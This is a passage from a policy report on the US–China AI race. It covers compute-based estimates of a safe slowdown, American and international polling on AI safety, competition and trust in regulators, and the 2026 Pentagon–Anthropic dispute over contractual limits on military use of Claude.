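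A leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, because more companies share the American total. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that the extra compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5, when both companies have equally capable AI. If the same relationship holds for smaller differences, an American company could spend twice as much compute on research as its Chinese counterpart and go about 1.4 times as fast, with more than 40% of its compute left for safety, security and customers.

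The advantage in compute would matter even if both countries' models were equally good, because the United States could run about nine times as many of them. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research. If American developers together used the same amount for research, they would have 8.5 of their nine units left to run AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. That is 17 times as much as China's remaining half unit. This is a strong reply to the fear that losing a few months in model quality means losing everything, but it is weaker where quality matters more than numbers, since a thousand copies of a model that cannot find a software flaw might not find it together either.

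Parrack also suggests that pacing might not reduce overall speed. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and more careful work might have avoided some of these delays. Slower development would also give companies time to protect their models from foreign spies, who could otherwise wipe out a lead overnight. Both benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured how many setbacks a slower company avoids, and extra time improves security only if companies use it for that.

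### How the advantage could fail

Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

China could gather its chips in one national project while American chips remained divided among competing companies. The forecasting group AI Futures Project, in *Why America Wins*, says this division is why five times as much compute might give the US a lead of only three to six months. In its scenario, China catches up partly by concentrating most of its chips in a single project. But according to Hindustan Times, each American technology giant has a larger number of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, so a pooled Chinese project would still be smaller than one that a single American giant could build. Pooling would also leave Chinese companies with fewer chips to serve their customers.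 Washington could respond by pooling American chips, though this would give more power to whoever ran the project.

Failing export controls are a more serious threat, because both the IFP and Forethought estimates start from the advantage in chips. Astral Codex Ten cites IFP projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips. If the ratio of total compute eventually fell from ten to two, the formula above implies a loss of about 7.5 months, compared with three days for the safety rules. Anyone who opposes those rules for fear of China therefore has far more reason to worry about chip sales.

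Chinese developers already get much of their compute from American chips. 80,000 Hours reports that they rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, and that this year they bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits. Enforcement can reduce this access. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% when Malaysia began to require export permits, and Z.ai reportedly postponed some of its models after the US government tightened the rules on renting chips in late 2026.

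China's own chips cannot yet fully replace Western ones. Epoch AI attributes this to restrictions on chipmaking machines and unreliable software for Chinese chips, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. A slowdown of several months would give Chinese chipmakers little time to catch up, but one lasting most of a decade could eliminate the chip advantage that was supposed to make slowing down safe.

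The hardest objection to answer is that the United States might lose its lead by accident and be unable to regain it. As long as people do most of the research, a company that falls three months behind can catch up by copying and spending more. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage believe that small leads will grow once AI does the research. If they are right, copying and spending more may no longer work. Parrack's estimate that an American company would do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one applies only when the two sides' AI is equally capable. If a Chinese company's AI made its research more than 1.9 times as productive as its American rival's, its lead would keep growing even after the American company returned to full speed.

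This danger is greatest if a slowdown bans automated research on one side only. It is also a reason for Americans to keep some of their lead in reserve. But Chinese developers would have to overtake American ones before they could pull away, and copying prepares them poorly for that. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, forbade its AI division to distil other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one of his reasons was that distillation can close the gap but makes it hard to truly surpass the leader.

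The US government might also notice a Chinese advance too late. Public tests can measure a model only after a company releases it, and the Chinese government would have good reason to delay releases if it expected to win. Chinese companies have so far released models quickly, which has made their progress fairly easy to follow, but they could stop doing so during a slowdown, when Americans would depend on those releases to track China's progress.

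Amodei's rule is that democracies can slow down by no more than the length of their lead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A government could choose a threshold in advance and end the slowdown if, for example, Chinese models came within three months of American ones. It would have to decide which measurement to use, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already less than three months behind on the day Moonshot released its weights.

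## Surveys and experiments on rivalry and the pace of AI

A government that slowed AI development would need voters to accept some risk to the American lead. Most Americans tell pollsters they would accept slower progress in return for safety, even when the question mentions China. Most also say they want the United States to lead the world in AI.

### Choosing between safety and speed

In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep its safety and security rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". The alternative was to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was high in both parties, at 79% among Republicans and 88% among Democrats.

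Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025 (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). About eight in ten preferred a careful approach to AI development that would manage potential risks to the country, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But a voter could have chosen the careful approach and assumed that the United States would stay ahead anyway.

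Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026 and made them choose whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead in AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority did, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

Many people also want AI to slow down when they aren't given this kind of choice. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

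### How much Americans care about leading

Enthusiasm for competition is much higher in polls that ask only about leadership. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. It was extremely or very important to 43%, somewhat important to 34%, and not too or not at all important to 22%. People over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to choose one of the top two answers. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to choose them (54% compared with 34%).

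In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of U.S. leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). According to *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% gave a score of 6 or higher, and 37% gave a 10. The same share, 72%, rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 6 or higher.

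Most of the difference between RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% comes from which answers each figure counts. RAND's includes scores as low as 6, just above the middle of the scale, and falls to about 45% if we count only scores of 9 and 10. Pew's rises to 77% if we add the people who said leadership was somewhat important. In both surveys, then, a little under half of Americans care a great deal about leading and about three quarters care at least somewhat. The comparison is rough because the surveys were a year apart and RAND asked about the use of AI as well as its development.

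A survey's answer options can also make concern look more intense. The Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) found that 75% of Americans were concerned that China would develop more advanced AI than the United States, down from 78% a year earlier. Respondents could say they were "extremely" or "somewhat" concerned, but not "very" concerned, and 45% chose "extremely".

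Much of this concern may be about China in general. In the same survey, 81% worried about Chinese spying on Americans and 80% about the Chinese government buying American land. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. It concluded that the worry comes from broader attitudes toward competition with China.

### Why both results can be true

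Most people who want safety rules also want the United States to lead. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others and 80% preferred to keep the safety rules, so at least 59% must have given both answers. In Change Research's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, majorities wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development, but majorities also wanted stricter rules at home, even if American companies became less competitive.

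RAND's respondents could rate the importance of leadership a 10 without saying what they would give up for it, so the survey does not support RAND's conclusion that Americans see AI as a race their country must win. The Reagan Institute asked about a possible trade deal in which the United States would ease restrictions on advanced technology with possible military uses, and China would supply rare earth minerals and buy more American farm products. 48% of respondents supported the deal and 44% opposed it.

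People may also rank other goals higher. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Some may doubt that safety rules would make the country lose its lead. That doubt would be reasonable for the rules passed so far, which would shorten the lead by days according to Astral Codex Ten's figures.

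In mid-September 2026, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults. Most wanted AI development to slow down but also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Those wishes are compatible if China slows down too, or if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead.

### Zhang and Dafoe's experiment

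In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave different arguments to randomly chosen groups to test whether an argument about China changes people's minds, which an ordinary poll cannot show. GovAI, a research centre then at the University of Oxford, published the results in January 2019, and its *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. YouGov supplied a sample of 2,000 adults matched to the American population. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, Zhang and Dafoe had registered their analysis in advance, which made it harder to search the data afterwards for a striking result.

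Everyone first read that an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other groups read one further message:

- The nationalist message reported calls for much more government investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo from a senior national security official, who said China's "21st Century Manhattan Project" had put it on a path to getting there first.
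- The war-risks message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control. It quoted Elon Musk, who called national competition for AI superiority the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking. He feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but thought that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

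Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the country should make a serious effort to cooperate with China and keep the race from becoming dangerous, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.’s advantages".

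The table combines the answers in GovAI's *Appendix B* with the correlations in *Appendix C*. A correlation of −1 would mean that support for one policy fell in exact proportion as support for the other rose, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

| Message | Agree with investing more | Disagree with investing more | Agree with cooperating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | −0.06 |
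| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | −0.03 |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% | −0.12 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | −0.01 |

Across all the groups, people's views of military investment and of cooperation were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The public did not treat the two policies as competing, though many strategists do.

Only the war-risks message had a clear effect, and only on views of military investment. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement by 27%, meaning that the average score fell from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by six.

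Even this effect may be partly due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe tested three messages on two statements, which makes six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% threshold. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents but did not reduce support for military investment, so the effect, if real, probably came from Musk's remark about a world war.

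The nationalist message did not increase support for military AI, which counts against the idea that officials can win people over just by invoking China. But even the control group had read about an arms race with China, so the experiment tested the effect of further arguments on people who already had the rivalry in mind, not the effect of first bringing it up.

The experiment took place more than four years before most Americans had heard of ChatGPT, and no later study appears to have repeated it. Newer studies address different questions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) uses an Ipsos poll of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, to examine what explains support for military AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a conjoint experiment, in which the features of a policy vary at random, to study which AI rules people in seven countries prefer.

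### What the wording changes

Without a newer experiment, the best available evidence on wording comes from comparing polls. One of these polls, by America's New Majority Project, asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

| Poll | What the question said about the cost of caution | Caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | AI develops more slowly | 80% | 9% |
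| Axios Harris, 2025 | AI progresses more slowly | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | No cost, but speed would keep the country ahead of China | about 80% | about 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | American companies may fall behind China | 67% | 14% |
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | No cost | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, second answer | China may become the world leader | 50% | 33% |

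The Axios Harris figures come from The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), and the AI Policy Institute figures come from Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*.

A brief mention of China seems to make little difference. In May 2026 Fox News asked 1,002 voters whether AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation, without naming China in either option. Voters chose protecting the public by 80% to 19% (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The result was almost the same the previous December, when the option for speed mentioned China.

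Dwelling on the threat seems to matter more. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, support for limits fell by 16 points after respondents heard about the threat from China, and support for the fastest possible development rose by 14. Limits were still 17 points more popular than speed. Some people may have changed their answer because they guessed the poll's purpose. The poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, so we can't tell how much of the shift was due to the threat.

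Letting people avoid choosing also changes the result. Gallup and Axios Harris found similar support for caution, but Gallup found 9% in favor of speed and 11% unsure, while Axios Harris found 23% in favor of speed and reported nobody as undecided. Some of the people who chose speed in the Axios Harris poll may have had no firm view.

The surveys in these comparisons differ in date, sample and subject as well as wording. A pollster could cheaply isolate the effect of wording by giving random groups versions of one question that differ only in whether they name China, mention a drawback or offer a middle option.

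### Who paid for the polls

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates more cautious AI development, commissioned a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 people. Five of its questions included the argument that America should have powerful AI before China, and a majority rejected that argument each time.

Its June 2024 poll of 1,040 people shows how much a sponsor's wording can matter. TIME reported that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which few people would oppose. Another question asked whether America should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing. Support for this was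 lower, at 50%, but still exceeded the 23% who preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations, paid for a poll that found AI guardrails and copyright protection more popular than leading China in technology. Jones (2026) notes in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that AI threatens the jobs of many of the coalition's members.

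America's New Majority Project, associated with the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich, warns by contrast that limits on American AI may let China take the lead. In its advice on using the poll, it notes that the Chinese threat can "soften support for restrictions". Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. Both organizations had reason to hope for more enthusiasm for speed than they found, so the public's preference for caution is more believable than if only advocates of caution had reported it.

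### Agreements with China

Americans are less sure about slowing AI development jointly with other countries. America's New Majority Project found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

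Support was much higher for a specific treaty with inspections. In August 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation described to 1,202 adults a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that fire without a human decision and have a United Nations agency inspect members' weapons. Respondents read arguments on both sides, including the warning that countries that refused to sign or cheated would gain an advantage. According to the program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 60% found the argument containing that warning convincing, yet 74% supported the treaty.

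At least 34% of respondents must therefore have supported the treaty even though they found the argument against it convincing, which shows that people can take an objection seriously without thinking it decisive. The argument also included claims that autonomous weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, so the survey cannot show how many people the warning about cheating persuaded. Inspections may also reassure people who would not trust China's word.

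### What respondents know and how they vote

Measurements of American and Chinese AI models put the United States ahead by months, but few Americans know this. In Pew's survey, only 12% thought the United States was more advanced in developing AI, while 36% thought China was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure.

Americans already underrated their country's AI research relative to China's in 2018. That year, Zhang and Dafoe asked one random group to rate American AI research and another to rate Chinese research. 46% rated American research "above average" or "best in the world", while 53% gave Chinese research one of those ratings. Only 15% of Americans expected their country to have the most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025).

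A different question can produce the opposite result. The British research firm Public First found in 2026 that just over half of Americans saw their country as the dominant AI superpower, as Dahlkamp reported in *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026). Pew also let people answer that they were unsure or saw a tie, but this does not easily explain the gap, because about three quarters of the people who gave those answers would have had to choose the United States to close it. People may have thought of the size of American technology companies when asked which country was "dominant", and of the technology itself when asked which was "more advanced".

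Someone who believes that China is already ahead may support safety rules because their own country has no lead to lose, or oppose them because it has to catch up. Correcting this mistaken belief could therefore raise or lower support for the rules. In 2019, Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing the effect of accurate information.

A preference for caution in a poll also doesn't imply support for a particular policy. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted, so its 80% may include some who would accept only a few weeks of testing and others who would accept a pause of several years. These polls also don't measure how people would vote. The Human Artistry Campaign calls its findings "a vote-moving issue", but a voter who wants slower AI may still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration.

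## Surveys on whom the public trusts to oversee AI

Anyone who wants safety rules for AI also has to decide who should write and enforce them. Most Americans want their government to regulate AI more than it does now, but most also doubt that it can do this well.

### Wanting more from a government people doubt

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March. In it, 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount, and 8% too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) chose "too little". When the center interviewed mostly the same people again in June and July, the overall share saying "too little" was 68% (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but a rise this small could be due to chance.

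Doubts about the government are about as common. In January, Fox News (2026) found that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had changed little since 2023. In February, 67% of adults told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop et al., *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In May, a CBS News (2026) and YouGov poll found that two-thirds of adults thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately.

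These majorities need not be the same people. If 65% want more regulation and 67% lack confidence in the regulator, as few as 32% could hold both views. Among Democrats, at least about 51% must hold both, because 77% want more regulation and 74% lack confidence. Among Republicans, the overlap could be as small as 14%. These limits are rough because they combine Annenberg's figures with Pew's.

Voters disagree about who else should oversee AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states and 33% were not sure. Balara reports that in the Fox News poll of May 2026, 54% thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments. These shares add up to far more than 100%, which means many voters want more than one body to share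 the responsibility.

### How the parties changed places

Democrats used to have more confidence than Republicans in the government to regulate AI. The table gives Pew's figures for the share of each party with little or no confidence. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Who would regulate or develop AI | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
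|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government, regulating AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies, developing and using AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

By March 2025, Republicans had become more trusting than Democrats. The Next Web (2026) cites a Pew survey from that month in which 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. Trump had been in office for about two months. Few voters can have followed his AI policy closely, so most were probably reacting to the change of president.

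Party explains only part of the doubt, however. Most of the president's own party lacked confidence in the government both in 2024, under President Biden (54% of Democrats), and in 2026, under Trump (61% of Republicans). The share in the other party was 13 to 16 points higher. Another change of president might make Republicans the more doubtful party again without winning over a majority of the public. Even among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, one of the most confident groups in the Fox News poll, only 57% had confidence in federal regulation.

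Many Democrats also seem to distinguish the federal government from the people now running it. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the government to take the lead on AI (57% compared with 47%), although they had less confidence in it. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey.

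### Whom Americans would trust to run powerful AI

Unlike these polls, a RAND survey of 2,000 adults in spring 2025 included an international body as an option. This was the same survey that found wide support for American leadership in AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10.

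Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. They could pick the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above".

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, but the list had no "don't know" option, so this group may also include people who firmly believe that nobody on the list deserves their trust. They would be much harder to win over with a good proposal than people who are undecided. Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

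The wording makes these answers harder to interpret, because managing and operating AI is different from overseeing it. A respondent might want a company to run its own models and a federal agency to inspect them, but could give only one answer. Some may have chosen a public-private partnership because it came closest to that arrangement.

Sargent and colleagues used a regression to find which attitudes went with each choice among people of similar age, income and sex. The regression compares the odds of choosing each arrangement with the odds of choosing "none of the above". The table converts their coefficients into multipliers for each extra point on an attitude's scale, which runs up to 10. A multiplier of 1.14 means the odds are 14% higher for each extra point when the other attitudes are the same.

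| Choice | Importance of monitoring AI | Importance of US leadership | Concern about Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Private firms | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Public-private partnership | 1.02 (unclear) | 1.28 | 1.04 (unclear) |
| Multinational partnership | 1.23 | 1.18 | 0.96 (unclear) |

"Unclear" marks results that chance could easily explain. People who were more concerned about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but not a multinational partnership. Someone who rated this concern at 10 had about twice the odds of choosing the US government as a similar person who rated it at 5. Strong support for monitoring was most clearly associated with choosing a multinational partnership. People who thought American leadership was important were more likely to choose each arrangement, even a foreign government,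 so this attitude may mainly distinguish people who have views about AI from people who don't.

These are correlations, so worrying about China may not cause anyone to trust Washington. The regression does not control for party affiliation. Republicans trusted the government more than Democrats did when RAND ran its survey, and if they also worried more about China, party could account for some of the link. The published results also compare each choice only with "none of the above", so they do not test directly whether concern about China moves people from a multinational body to a national one. If it does, officials who stress the Chinese threat could reduce support for the kind of international body that might supervise a joint slowdown.

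### An experiment in seven countries

Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, the political scientists who wrote *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025. They chose Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

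- Their purpose was either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation.
- Either governments or technology companies would develop them.
- They would apply either nationally or internationally.

Across all countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. That average includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose, so people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time when the purposes differed. Their preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong as their preference for safety.

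Many of these preferences were probably weak, because respondents picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time. This does not distort the comparison, since each feature appeared equally often in both positions. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were much the same without them.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between people's trust in their government and their support for AI regulation. Support was stronger among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it. Support for regulation seems to depend more on worry about AI than on trust in government, which would explain why so many Americans want more regulation from a government they doubt. Annenberg's results fit this explanation. Among Americans who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country, 83% said the government had done too little, compared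 with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect.

The finding about trust is less certain than the main results. Lundgren and Tallberg registered their main hypotheses in advance, but this analysis was exploratory. They also measured general confidence in government, and someone may trust a government to run schools or collect taxes but not to understand frontier AI.

Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation and wanted governments, not companies, to develop the rules. They had no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while people in the other five countries preferred international ones. International regulation was least popular in the two countries whose participation any agreement to slow frontier AI would need most. The American result also suggests that the appeal of multinational partnerships in RAND's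 survey may be limited, since RAND's respondents chose from a longer list and many selected none of the options.

### Trust in other countries' governments

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents a 2025 survey by the polling firm Ipsos in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the 30 countries shown. The average was 54%, and Singapore had the highest share, at 81%. Japan (32%), Hungary (33%) and Great Britain (39%) were not far above the United States.

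Pew asked a similar question in 25 countries that spring. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, with a range from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. In the United States, 44% did and 47% did not.

The two surveys have similar averages but differ on particular countries. In Pew's survey, about two-thirds or more of people in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia trusted their country to regulate AI. In the Ipsos survey, just under half of people in each of the three trusted their government to do so. Part of the difference may come from Pew's use of the word "country" and Ipsos's use of "government", because someone who dislikes the current ministers may still trust the courts and the civil service. The 13-point gap between the two American figures may have the same cause.

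According to Stanford HAI, Pew also found that a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Americans trusted the European Union (43%) about as much as their own country. Neither the United States nor China could therefore expect much trust abroad if it used a lead in AI to set global rules.

### How to read answers from China

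No comparable figure exists for how much Chinese people trust their own government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports views of China as a regulator, but Pew did not conduct the survey in China. The Ipsos chart on trust in government also omits China, although Ipsos provided Chinese data for other questions.

The experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg included 2,036 people in China. Their average support for regulating AI was 5.59 on a seven-point scale, the highest of the seven countries and slightly above the American average of 5.40. But Chinese respondents gave higher ratings to every kind of proposal, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute mainly to how people in different countries use rating scales. The small difference in support for regulation may have the same cause.

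Making people choose between two proposals avoids this problem, because nobody can favour both. Given this choice, Chinese respondents leaned towards safety over innovation, but the preference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Their preference for governments over technology companies was stronger than in any other country surveyed.

Even with a forced choice, some people in China may have picked government authorities because choosing companies could look like criticism of the state. This is less of a concern with safety and innovation, since official policy praises both. Chinese respondents may also have understood "regulation" differently, because China's binding AI rules mainly control content and services to the public.

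Researchers can encourage candour with a list experiment. They give two random groups the same list of statements, add a sensitive one to the second group's list, and ask everyone only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two averages shows what share of people agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has to admit it. A list experiment on whether the Chinese government can be trusted to control AI would be more informative than a direct question.

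### Competence, motive and party

Some people doubt the government as an overseer because they think officials lack the skill. Others suspect that officials would serve the companies or themselves, and still others dislike the party in power. Hiring experts would address the first doubt but not the second, which calls for courts and inspectors whom the president does not control. An election may shift the third from one party's supporters to the other's.

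Surveys can detect the effect of party most easily, because pollsters can repeat a question under different presidents, as Pew did. Poushter and colleagues also found that supporters of the governing party had more trust in their country's regulation of AI in most of the countries Pew surveyed, so the effect is not limited to Trump or the United States.

The American confidence polls are much worse at separating competence from motive. Pew asked about regulating AI "effectively", and Fox News asked about the ability to regulate it properly. Respondents would express doubt whether they thought regulators were incompetent or skilled but corrupt. The Ipsos question about regulating "responsibly" is closer to a question about motive, but it still covers competence.

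CBS News did ask about motives, but only those of AI companies. Large majorities thought the companies were promoting AI use to gain power and to replace human workers. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of voters considered big technology companies a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47% said the opposite. In 2019, 58% named the government and 35% the companies. Calling an institution a threat suggests fear of what it would do with its power, so these answers are probably better evidence of perceived motives than the confidence polls are.

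People may judge the government differently as a user of AI than as its regulator. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) subtracts the share of Americans who distrust an institution to use AI responsibly from the share who trust it. AI companies scored −14, and the federal government scored lower. Someone who fears technology companies more than government might therefore want federal regulation of AI but few federal uses of it. Military AI may be a partial exception for people who trust their country. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Americans with more trust in the United States supported military AI more, though this too is only a correlation.

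The Civic Health and Institutions Project asked Americans in a 2025 survey of all 50 states, included in Stanford HAI's report, whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Of those surveyed, 41% expected it not to go far enough, 27% expected it to go too far, and about a third were not sure. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. People who expect too little regulation and people who expect too much might both tell Pew that they lack confidence in the government, but only those who expect too little would welcome a stronger regulator.

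A conjoint experiment could separate distrust of regulators' competence from distrust of their motives by asking people to choose between hypothetical regulators whose features vary at random. These features could include whether the staff are experts, whether the regulator answers to the president or an independent board, and whether officials can later take jobs with AI companies. If expertise had little effect on people's choices and independence had a large one, the main problem would be distrust of motives, and hiring more engineers would do little to solve it.

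## The US government's conflicts with Anthropic in 2026

Polls can measure how much people trust the government with AI, but not whether it deserves that trust. Two conflicts with Anthropic in 2026 provide more direct evidence. In a contract dispute, the Pentagon insisted on using Anthropic's AI without two limits the company had set, which bears on whether the government can be trusted to use AI. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which bears on whether the government can be trusted to oversee AI.

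### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of the dispute is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. Anthropic's rules for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were looser than those for its other customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

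These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, the company could not see how the military used it, change it or switch it off. At first the Pentagon did not regard the limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to either designate it a supply chain risk, treating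 it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but not a company's chief executive. A supplier's limits might also hinder the military during a battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects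 to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

Hegseth also told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Supporters of his position can add that China's armed forces are unlikely to accept limits from a Chinese AI company, so such limits would hurt only the American military.

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, Amodei told the Pentagon that AI allows things that "existing law was not written to address". The weapons limit could therefore lapse as models improved, but the surveillance limit would be needed until Congress changed the law.

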